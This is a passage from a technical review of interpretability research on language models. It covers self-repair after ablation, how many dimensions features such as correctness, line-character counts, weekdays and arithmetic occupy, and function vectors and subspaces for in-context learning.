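However, these backup heads were already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57, so "dormant" is too strong a word for them. Their response also grew almost linearly as the researchers weakened the name-movers, which is what Ahmad and colleagues would predict. Removing a backup head caused an average loss of 0.047 with the name-movers at full strength, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as the researchers reduced the name-movers' outputs by a quarter at a time.

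Ahmad and colleagues also tested this circuit, using two of the name-movers as the core. The contributions of seven of the ten later heads varied linearly with the core's signal, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven heads are known backups. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens, so a backup can count as a counterweight even if it never opposes the correct answer.

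Gong and colleagues' own theoretical example of a perfectly dormant backup shows that a linear response is consistent with both accounts. The usual path supplies a signal q, which is 1 when the path is intact and 0 when it is gone, and the backup adds 1 − q. In the intact model the backup adds nothing, so neither measuring its activation nor removing it there can distinguish it from an irrelevant component. Yet its contribution is linear in q, with a slope of −1. The accounts differ on whether the contribution starts at zero or at some existing value, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out components that start at zero in other settings.

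The two studies give different results for at least one head, the sixth in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. In Ahmad and colleagues' test, its slope was too small to distinguish from zero. But one team removed three heads and the other swapped two, and they measured contributions differently. When Ahmad and colleagues used different reference values, they found reliable slopes for all ten heads, including this one.

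Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, also found more than one source of repair. They removed the ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to copying the correct name, and the rest of the model made up 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Of this 0.97, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 from a net increase in other components' contributions, and 0.14 from normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues may be right that many responses have the same graded form, but the repair comes from both weaker suppression and larger contributions from other components.

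### What weak and strong ablation results support

A direction can be important even if removing it barely changes the model's behaviour, because other components can compensate. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 to the logit difference in Pythia models of different sizes. In the 410-million-parameter model, other components added back about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly higher than it began. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by 0.38. The drop understated the heads' direct contribution in both models, but much more in the smaller one. If this pattern holds for other tasks, small effects are least reliable as evidence of unimportance when they come from small models.

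When ablating a direction has little effect, one way to check the result is to repeat the ablation while holding the components suspected of compensating at their original outputs, as Gong and colleagues did. If the behaviour then fails, the first result understated the direction's importance. Freezing every later component would be a mistake, because it would also block the ones that normally carry the direction's effect to the output.

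If removing a direction greatly weakens a behaviour and matched controls have little effect, that is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the direction, because the rest of the network did not make up the loss. But the size of the loss doesn't measure how much of the information the direction holds. Later components that pass on the direction's information can add to the loss, while those that normally counteract the direction can reduce it, so the total can be larger or smaller than the direction's own contribution. The 71% fall in the sentiment experiment therefore shows that Pythia-2.8b depends heavily on the direction, but not that the direction holds 71% of the sentiment information.

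An ablation can also produce a strong result because it overshoots. At a dose of −3, it removes information but also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If the prompts come in matched pairs, setting the coefficient to each pair's midpoint avoids this push.

### The part of the verdict that survives

Swapping the core did not reverse the average true-or-false verdict, so the verdict does not depend on the core alone. About half of the total effect remained after the swap, and the average verdict reversed only at doses between −1 and −3, beyond the values the core takes on either statement.

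The share of the surviving effect that comes from self-repair varies by model. In Llama, the slopes of all 18 counterweights add up to a rise of about 0.4 between the intact model and the full swap, while 3.67 of the total effect survived. Most of the surviving effect must have come from elsewhere, unless the search missed important compensators. In Qwen, the contribution of a single counterweight rose by 4.73, from −5.74 to −1.01. This rise is more than half the size of the 8.46 that survived, so self-repair may have hidden much of what Qwen's core does.

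These results count against the idea that one or two neurons hold the whole verdict, but they don't rule out a low-rank code in the residual stream. Swapping a neuron's activation changes only what that neuron adds. Other neurons and attention heads may write along the same direction, and the swap doesn't remove their contributions. The surviving verdict could therefore lie along the core's write direction, along a few others or across hundreds. To find out, researchers would have to swap the state's coefficient along the core's write direction, just after the core's layer, and compare the effect with that of swapping the whole state.

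## How many dimensions do other interpretable features need?

Cho and colleagues directly counted the dimensions of answer correctness, a feature closely related to the true-or-false verdict. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that elicit common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They ran these answers through eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and recorded the state at the last token.

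### Correctness

A probe on the full state ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 80–97% of the time, depending on the model. Cho and colleagues then limited the probe to a few directions, those whose coefficients varied most closely with correctness. In every model, the probe scored best with two to eight dimensions and worse with more. The drop was large in GPT-2 but tiny in Qwen2.5-14B, where the score fell from 0.951 with two dimensions to 0.939 with 32.

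A linear probe uses a single direction, however many dimensions it is given, so these figures don't show that correctness takes up two to eight dimensions. The extra dimensions only help the probe find a better direction. A probe given one dimension already scored 0.72 in GPT-2 and 0.93 in Qwen2.5-14B, and adding the others raised the score by no more than 0.07 in any model. Checking whether a state was closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones worked about as well as any of the more elaborate classifiers.

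Cho and colleagues base their claim about causal dimensions on DAS, which they ran on five models with subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions. The best size was five dimensions in GPT-2, one in GPT-2 Large and three in the other models, hence their limit of five. But scores at 32 dimensions were only 0.01–0.03 lower, and a 32-dimensional subspace can contain any smaller one, so the drop probably comes from larger subspaces being harder to train. The scores also measure detection, not how often the model's own answer changed. The experiment is good evidence that a few dimensions are enough to predict correctness on this dataset, but weak evidence that the information is nowhere else in the model.

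The count also applies to only one dataset at a time, because probes trained on a single dataset transfer poorly to others. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18–0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, where guessing would score 0.5, so they often ranked incorrect answers above correct ones. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99 there, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one (cosine similarity 0.08). A model may therefore need few dimensions to represent correctness on each dataset but more to represent it in general.

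### Why erasing a signal from a detector isn't enough

Cho and colleagues also erased the correctness direction from the recorded states of five models and reran the detection test. Scores fell to 0.48–0.51, no better than guessing. This shows that the detector depends on the direction, but it doesn't show whether the model itself depends on it.

Suppose a state has three numbers. The first two are both 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The third is unrelated to correctness and is the only one that later layers use. Erasing the direction (0.707, 0.707, 0) sets the first two numbers to zero, so the detector can only guess whether an answer is correct, but the model's output stays the same.

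To show that the model needs a direction, researchers have to remove it while the model runs and let the later layers compute the output without it, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. Erasure also can't show how many dimensions a feature uses. Cho and colleagues point out that, for a feature with two values, removing one direction is in theory enough to prevent any linear detector from finding the feature, so successful erasure doesn't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one.

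Their steering experiment is better evidence that the model uses the direction. Steering along the probe's direction shifted Qwen2-7B's error rate by 9.1 points, compared with 0.8 points for a random direction and 0.3 for one perpendicular to the probe's. Across six models, steering along the probe's direction shifted the error rate by 2.8–10.0 points.

### Counting the characters in a line

A character count can take many more values than correctness can. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The model needs this number to continue text with a fixed line width, such as source code or old emails. Because it receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add up the tokens' lengths, compare the total with the width of earlier lines and determine whether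 the next word will fit.

The researchers wrapped prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's states after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these 150 averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, and position along the curve gives the character count.

The model represents the character count as a curve in six dimensions. After layer 1, a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, which on its own could suggest that the model stores the count along one line. A dictionary method related to sparse autoencoders found ten features that together cover the curve, each active over part of the range, such as 35 to 55 characters.

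To test whether the model uses this subspace, Gurnee and colleagues removed it at one early layer and compared the result with removing random subspaces of the same rank. Removing the original subspace greatly worsened predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. This is good evidence that the subspace matters specifically for predicting line breaks.

They also changed the model's character count directly. In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the last line so far has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit. The researchers subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. Making this change only within the six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line. They don't report the same edit with fewer dimensions, so fewer might also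 be enough.

The number of dimensions falls as the calculation proceeds. Later, the model represents how many characters remain before the limit, and two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in that quantity. Removing or editing these two dimensions also affected line breaks. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces. A single direction then separates words that fit from words that don't, with a ranking score of 0.91 on real text.

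All of these figures come from one model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks, so other models may not count in the same way.

### Why one number can need several dimensions

One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the curve is that a model can rotate a curve but can only stretch or shift a straight line. To detect that a line of text is nearly full, an attention head has to compare the current count i with the line width k, which it does by taking the dot product of their vectors. If the model stored both numbers along one straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing with i and has no peak near the end of the line of text.

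The model could instead store the count i as an angle, with coordinates (cos θi, sin θi), and the width k in the same way. If the head rotates the count forward by five steps, its dot product with the width becomes cos(θ(i + 5 − k)). As long as the angles stay within one turn, this is largest when i = k − 5, five characters before the limit, whatever the width. The researchers found heads that do something similar. Before a head applies its weights, the vectors for counts and widths have cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. Afterward, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate the space left precisely.

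The other reason is resolution. If 150 counts lay at equal intervals along a line from zero, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first. Shorter intervals would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. A circle keeps all the vectors the same length, but 150 counts on one circle are only 2.4 degrees, or 0.04 radii, apart.

Extra dimensions solve this problem. If we add a second circle of the same size that completes a turn every 15 characters, neighbouring counts are 24 degrees apart on it, or 0.42 radii. Counts of 10 and 25 share a position on the second circle but are 36 degrees apart on the first. With four dimensions, the model can distinguish neighbours about ten times as well without confusing distant counts. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is less regular, but it also gains resolution by bending through more dimensions. The number of characters remaining covers a smaller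 range, so two dimensions are enough to represent it.

### Days and months on a circle

Days of the week have a circular order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar SAE features. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be split this way, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle can't be, because each restricts the other. If one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

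To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 about days and 143 about months. At the token naming the day, they moved the state to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions.

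In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole state, and usually more than patching the five dimensions with the most variance. So two dimensions are enough to carry what the model needs from that token. The test is demanding because nothing else specific to the original day remains in the token's state. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, after the model had copied the day to the last token.

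GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so a model can have a well-formed representation that seems suited to a task and still do the task badly.

Researchers disagree about whether points between the states for two days mean anything. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average states for the seven days of the week. When they moved the state along this curve at layer 28 of 32, the model's probabilities shifted steadily from each day to the next. Moving it in a straight line between two days made the probabilities jump between days that aren't neighbours.

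In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) instead moved the state at layer 2 of the same model. The output changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each day and shifting quickly between days. Smooth changes at layer 28 may only reflect a direct link between the state and the final scores, since that layer is close to the output. Gupta et al. conclude that the circle holds seven separate states rather than a continuous scale, though they acknowledge that the scores for the day names account for part of the pattern.

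They also tested whether points between days on the circle represent the time of day. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Time of day has its own direction here, so representing both the day and the hour takes at least three dimensions, including the circle's two.

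Uncertainty about the day didn't produce states between the days on the circle either. As sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became less definite, the state moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it to the other day. In web text, the preceding words mostly shifted the states for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the states formed seven clusters.

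### Arithmetic on several circles

The circle supplies the day or month, but the model might not use the circle to calculate the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token in layer 18. Probes found no reliable circle for the resulting month at that token until layers 22 to 25.

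The strongest evidence comes from swaps between tasks. Feucht and colleagues inserted part of the model's state from a plain sum, "6+8=", into a question about months. The model then answered "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, inserting part of the state from a month question into a sum made the model produce the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never produced a month.

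This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two studies looked at different steps. Engels and colleagues changed which day the model read at the day's own token, while Feucht and colleagues studied how, at the last token, the model combined the day with the number of days.

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find the subspaces for the starting month or day, the number to add and the result. Their best subspaces had eight dimensions for days and months and 16 for hours and ordinary addition. Just before the MLP in layer 18, interchange interventions on the two inputs gave the predicted answer in over 95% of cases on the calendar and clock tasks. But the best size was usually the largest they tried, so these sizes may reflect the limit of the search rather than the number of dimensions the model needs. DAS can also exaggerate a subspace's effect.

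The sum lies on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so it takes up more than two dimensions. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position on the circle with period 10. Yet just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

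Earlier work had found a similar code for the numbers being added. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) modelled the state at a number's token in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J as a straight line combined with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. This takes nine functions of the number, but one is zero for every whole number, so only eight vary.

They then replaced the state at the token with the value this formula predicts for another number. The table gives the largest average change in the score of the new answer at any layer:

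| What replaces the state | Change in score | Share of whole-state effect |
|---|---|---|
| The actual state | 8.34 | 100% |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 | 86% |
| Four circles only | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine dimensions with most variance | 6.13 | 74% |
| A polynomial in the number | 3.09 | 37% |

Nine well-chosen functions thus reproduce most of the effect of a state with thousands of dimensions. The polynomial did much worse, so the circles matter, not just the number of terms. But the formula is incomplete, as it did worse than the highest-variance dimensions when the task was to divide by 5 and round down, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation. The model therefore probably stores more about a number than addition requires. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) describes a related code in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with a separate circle for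 each decimal digit. Shifting a digit by five places on its circle often changed the number accordingly.

### Languages

Models seem to need very few directions to represent the language of a text. When Deng and colleagues ranked SAE features for each language, the top feature usually scored far above the rest. These features also respond to context. In Gemma 2 2B, putting Spanish words before a French or Korean noun made the noun activate the Spanish feature more strongly and its own language's feature less strongly.

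In their experiments, the researchers chose to remove two features per language and didn't measure how many a language needs. The extra damage from removing both French features together is what we would expect if either could partly substitute for the other. It also means that one direction is too few for French in some layers.

The features also overlap between languages. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it also hurt performance on Spanish. Some of these directions may therefore represent something the two languages share.

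### Values that a probe can read but the output doesn't receive

In the counting and calendar studies, changing a representation changed the output. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) describe a case where equally readable values fail this kind of test. They trained small ten-layer transformers, which aren't language models, from scratch to find the digit at position D when a number N is written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15.

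The standard formula is to calculate B^D, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder after dividing by B. In the example, these steps give 16, 15.94, 15 and 15. The networks answered 99.83% of new problems correctly, and probes could recover the value from each step. At the token containing D, a linear probe explained all of the variance in B^D and 96% of the variance in N/B^D. A probe given only N, B and D explained 25% and 50%, respectively. These results suggest that the networks follow the formula, but don't establish it.

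Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the output positions read from the token containing D with what they would have read there in another problem. If this connection carried N/B^D, using a problem with a different N should change the answer. Using a different N or a different B changed none of the answers. When the other problem had a different D, the networks gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time.

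The connection therefore carries D but not the intermediate results, even though probes can read those results at the token where it starts. The probes could also read many of these values in untrained networks, so some of their success must come from the structure of the network and its input. Another part of a trained network could still use the intermediate values, but a search for a small set of connections that could do the task found that N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes. Keeping about 20% of the connections preserved 93.4% accuracy.

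### Comparing the features

The dimension counts below aren't directly comparable because they come from different kinds of test. Some are the smallest number that worked best, while others are the number the researchers chose to test.

| Feature | Model | Dimensions | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Pythia-2.8b | 1 | Removal at all tokens and layers | Logit difference falls by 71% |
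| Correctness of an answer | Qwen2-7B | 1 | Steering | Error rate shifts by 9.1 points |
| Correctness of an answer | Five models | 1–5 | DAS | Detection scores of 0.76–0.94 |
| Characters since the last line break | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6 | Removal and editing | Line-break predictions suffer; the edit changes whether the line breaks |
| Characters remaining in the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | Removal and editing | As above |
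| Day or month named in a question | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 2 | Changing the point on the circle and averaging the rest | Nearly the whole-state effect in early layers |
| Time of day | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | Steering | Predicted hour moves 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 later |
| Inputs to day and month sums | Llama-3.1-8B | 8, the most tried | DAS | Over 95% of answers as predicted |
| A number to be added | GPT-J | 9, of which 8 vary | Replacing the state with a fitted formula | 86% of the whole-state effect |
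| Language of a text | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 2, chosen in advance | Removal | Predictions worsen mainly in that language |
| N/B^D in the digit task | Small transformers | Not measured | Replacing what the output reads from one token | No answers change when N or B differs |

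## Can a few directions carry a whole task?

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model usually continues with "slow", although the prompt doesn't mention opposites. This is called in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. To answer, the model has to represent both the task and the word to apply it to. In 2023, two groups found that a vector taken from such a prompt could make a model do the task without any examples.

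### One vector per task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes their procedure in detail. For each task, they average each head's output over many prompts that contain examples of the task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and insert one head's average output at a time to measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

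We use the vector by adding it to the middle-layer state at the last token of a prompt without examples, such as "fast:". Todd and colleagues found that the vector also works in ordinary sentences that look nothing like the prompts it came from, and that the sum of two vectors sometimes triggers a combination of their tasks. The vectors often encode which outputs are possible, but this information alone was not enough to rebuild them.

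Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed task vectors in the same year. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that a task vector comes directly from the residual stream, with no search for important heads. It is the entire state at one token of a prompt with examples, and it replaces the state in a prompt without examples. Its success shows that the task information gathers at one token, but gives little evidence about how many of the state's thousands of dimensions the task needs.

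Function vectors are better evidence for a low-rank code because each task uses a single added direction. Averaging over many prompts also removes most of what is specific to any one question, so the vector has to carry the task rather than a particular answer. But adding a vector is a form of steering, so it doesn't show that the model depends on that direction when it processes examples without the added vector.

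Function vectors and task vectors proved much less reliable in later tests than the first results suggested. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried both on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included giving opposites, past tenses and capital cities, and translating words. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples.

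| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because each is the highest score from any setting tried for that combination. The best layer and the best strength for the function vector both varied widely between models and tasks.

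A vector's failure does not prove that the model has no compact representation of the task, since the vector may have come from the wrong token or gone into the wrong layer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors tend to appear only at the colon just before an answer. It found no function vectors that worked in Google's Gemma 3 models.

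The number of heads involved also varies. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until Da Silva and colleagues included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. This is evidence against the idea that a few heads hold the task, but it is compatible with a low-rank code in the residual stream, because the outputs of 512 heads still add up to one vector.

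Different sets of heads can also produce a working vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from what ordinary text predicts. On one language task, only two of the ten heads it chose were also chosen by the original method. Yet when both vectors were built by simple addition, the one from the new set scored 0.40 and the one from the original set scored 0.27. Either the two shared heads account for most of the vector's effect, or several groups of heads write similar task information.

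### Thirty-four relations in 73 dimensions

These experiments don't test whether the rest of the state also carries the task. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by patching a small subspace and its complement separately.

Tang and colleagues start from a simplified picture in which in-context learning is a regression problem. An input x has d numbers, and the correct answer is w·x for some unknown w. For every task, w = Uβ, where U is a fixed matrix with d rows and r columns, so tasks differ only in the r numbers in β. If a learner estimates w from examples, the main part of its error depends on r, which is small, and not on d. The remaining error comes from directions outside the subspace spanned by U's columns that are correlated with directions inside it. They reason that a language model that works similarly should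 hold its estimate of β in a few directions, though they stress that the mathematics doesn't prove this about real models.

The researchers tested this idea in Llama-3-8B on 34 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, with 90 test questions for each. A clean prompt gave 12 examples of one relation. A corrupted prompt kept the format but destroyed the pattern, for instance by shuffling the answers. Patching the whole state at the last token had almost no effect up to layer 14. The effect became visible at about layer 15 and rose steeply after layer 21. The researchers chose layer 30 of 32.

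The researchers found the subspace by comparing states with answers. The matrix H holds the last-token states from n clean prompts, one per row, and the matching row of Y holds the vector that the model's output matrix assigns to the first token of the correct answer. The matrix HᵀY/n measures how each coordinate of the state varies with each coordinate of the answer vector. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the shared variation they explain. The researchers kept the smallest number of directions that together explained 98% of that variation, which was 73 in the main experiment.

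They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and on a translation task. The translation examples pair English words with French or Spanish ones without labeling the target language, so the model has to infer it.

| | Llama-3-8B, 34 relations | Qwen2.5-7B, relations | Llama-3-8B, French or Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the subspace | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |
| Accuracy before patching | 40.0% | 32.5% | About 0% |
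| Accuracy with clean examples | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Whole state patched | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Subspace patched | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Complement patched | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Share of the gap the subspace restores | 78.8% | 83.7% | 40.5% |

In the main experiment, the clean examples raise accuracy by 26 points. Patching 73 dimensions restores 20.5 of those points, and patching the other 4,023 restores none. These results closely match what we would expect from a concentrated code at this site. However, the model answers 40% of the questions correctly before any patching, so the experiment measures what the clean examples add, not everything the model needs to recall a fact.

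The researchers also took the subspace component of a state from a prompt about one relation and inserted it into a prompt about another. The answer followed the inserted relation in 58.8% of cases, against 2.5% with no intervention. A random subspace of the same rank gave 2.3%, and one fitted to an unrelated task gave 3.3%. Swapping the entire state changed the answer in 76% of cases one way and 64% the other, about as often as the model answers correctly when the examples show the new relation.

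### Does the subspace hold the task or the answer?

These results would look much the same if the 73 dimensions held only the answer. Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace to the answer tokens and tested it two layers before the end, where a few directions are almost certain to control the output.

The patches can't separate the two explanations, because both runs use the same question. Suppose the clean examples pair countries with their capitals, and the question is about France. Patching the subspace into the corrupted run should produce "Paris" whether the subspace holds the task ("give the capital") or the answer ("Paris"). The swaps have the same problem, because they use items that appear in both relations. Replacing the component for France's capital with the one for France's language should change the answer to "French" under either explanation.

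A better test would take the component from a question about Italy's capital and insert it into a question about France's. The model would answer "Paris" if the subspace holds the task and "Rome" if it holds the answer. Function vectors already pass a similar test, because a vector averaged over many questions makes the model answer new ones correctly.

The size of the subspace also suggests that it contains more than the task. If each relation had a fixed vector, 34 directions would be enough to hold them all, yet the method selected 73. The mismatch is much larger for translation, where one direction could distinguish French from Spanish but the method selected 92. A subspace fitted to answers would need directions for many different words, which would explain both numbers. The exact size also depends on the 98% threshold and the amount of data. Estimating the subspace from more prompts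 reduced its size from 69 to 61.

The control with an unrelated task is ambiguous for the same reason. A subspace fitted to one task's answers may leave out the directions for a second task's answers, so we would expect it to fail on the second task even if neither task's subspace represents a task.

Tang and colleagues offer evidence that the subspace encodes the relation and not the format of the prompt. They wrote prompts for five relations in three formats and measured how well the states clustered, on a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Within the subspace, clustering by relation scored 0.411 and clustering by format scored −0.007. In the complement, the scores were 0.022 and 0.173. These results rule out a subspace that mainly encodes format, but the subspace could still encode answers instead of the relation. Answers to the same relation resemble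 one another (all capitals are cities, for example), so a subspace of answers would also cluster by relation.

Earlier layers are more informative because the model has computed less of the answer by then. The researchers fitted a separate subspace at every layer and repeated the swaps. In the middle layers, swapping the whole state began to redirect answers, but swapping only the subspace still had little effect. They suggest that the model has the task information at that point but has not yet compressed it into a few directions. The middle layers may instead already hold the task in a few directions that a method fitted to answer tokens cannot find.

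In another experiment, the complement was also useful. The researchers measured how adding examples changed the state, split this change into its subspace and complement parts, and added each part separately to a run without examples. With one example, the complement gave 39% accuracy and the subspace 51%. With more examples, the complement reached 58%, the subspace about 66% and the full model 75%. If accuracy without examples was again about 40%, the complement restored roughly half of the accuracy gained from the examples. Tang and colleagues accept that the subspace is the main carrier of task information, but not the only one.

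They also added noise to the states. Noise about twice as long as the state cut accuracy to just over 20% when confined to the subspace, and left it at roughly two-thirds when confined to the complement. But confining noise of a given length to 73 dimensions makes it far stronger in each of them, so noise in a random 73-dimensional subspace would have been a fairer comparison.

There is good evidence that a few dozen directions near the end of the network hold most of what the examples contribute to the answer, but only weak evidence that the task itself is represented in those directions.

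### Known tasks and new tasks

A model may also represent familiar and unfamiliar tasks differently. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied this in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, using small networks that they trained from scratch, which let them control every task. In one experiment, the network has to predict the next roll of a biased six-sided die. The input doesn't identify the die, so the network has to infer the probabilities from the rolls so far. The other experiments used linear regression and Markov chains, which are random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the previous one.

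Yan and colleagues define a task's vector as the network's average state after a long sequence from that task, minus its average state over all tasks. When they trained a network on only three dice, its states stayed close to the plane through the three task vectors. A state's position in the plane reflected how likely each die was, given the rolls so far. If die A was 70% likely, die B 20% and die C 10%, the state was near 0.7 times A's vector plus 0.2 times B's plus 0.1 times C's. Moving the state to another point in the plane shifted the network's predictions towards those of the corresponding mixture of dice.

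Two dimensions are therefore enough to choose among three known dice, but they can't describe every possible die. A six-sided die has six probabilities that add up to 1, so five of them can vary freely. A network that predicts new dice accurately needs directions outside the plane. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for any set of tasks that varies in many more ways than the task vectors can express.

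To see where those directions lie, they trained networks on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare ones. Networks trained with few rare tasks treated a new task as a blend of the familiar ones. Networks trained with many learned to estimate new tasks from the sequence itself, and their states on new tasks became nearly orthogonal to the plane of the common tasks.

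Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since two random low-rank subspaces in 128 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The researchers therefore removed each subspace in turn. In the table, 100% means the intervention cancelled everything the network gains from context, and a higher figure means it made the network perform worse than it does with no context.

| Network | Common-task subspace removed: common tasks | Common-task subspace removed: new tasks | New-task subspace removed: common tasks | New-task subspace removed: new tasks |
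|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Removing random subspaces of the same rank had an effect of only 1.9–3.0%. The large figures for new tasks may still be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used optimisation to search for the new-task subspace and subtracted more than the whole component along it, which reverses the component's sign instead of setting it to zero. But neither choice explains why the damage was so selective, so the result is strong evidence that these networks use different directions for known and new tasks.

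Some tasks have no compact vector. Yan and colleagues also scattered a string of 20 balanced brackets among random symbols and trained a network to predict the sequence. The network stored the whole history of brackets. The full list of brackets so far left only about 3% of the variation in the network's states unexplained, whereas a running count of open brackets, which might seem a sufficient summary, left 58–84% unexplained.

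In pretrained language models, the evidence is only observational. The researchers examined 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on tasks that Todd and colleagues used, such as translation and opposites. As examples accumulated, the states moved towards the vector of the correct task. When the researchers made the tasks unnatural by transforming the input or the answer, the states stayed nearly orthogonal to the subspace of the ordinary tasks in every model except Gemma-3-4B. If interventions confirm this pattern, a subspace fitted to familiar tasks will miss much of what a model uses to learn unfamiliar ones.

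### Which directions in the weights does a task need?

One can also look for a small set of directions in the weights, which stay the same for every prompt. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applies singular value decomposition to each weight matrix in GPT-2 small, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple steps. Each step measures the input's coefficient along one direction, multiplies it by a fixed number called the singular value, and writes the result along another direction.

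Each attention head in GPT-2 small has a matrix of rank 64 that determines where the head attends and one of rank 65 that determines what it copies. Together, the heads and MLPs have about 37,000 singular directions. The researchers gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1 and trained these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many directions as possible. They counted a direction as kept if its weight stayed above 0.01.

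They trained a separate set of weights, or mask, for each of three tasks. The first is IOI. In the second, the model must predict a year later than the one given, as in "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13". In the third, it must predict the pronoun that comes next in sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". The table's direction counts are estimates from the ranks and the published shares. KL divergence measures how far the new predictions are from the original ones, with 0 meaning identical.

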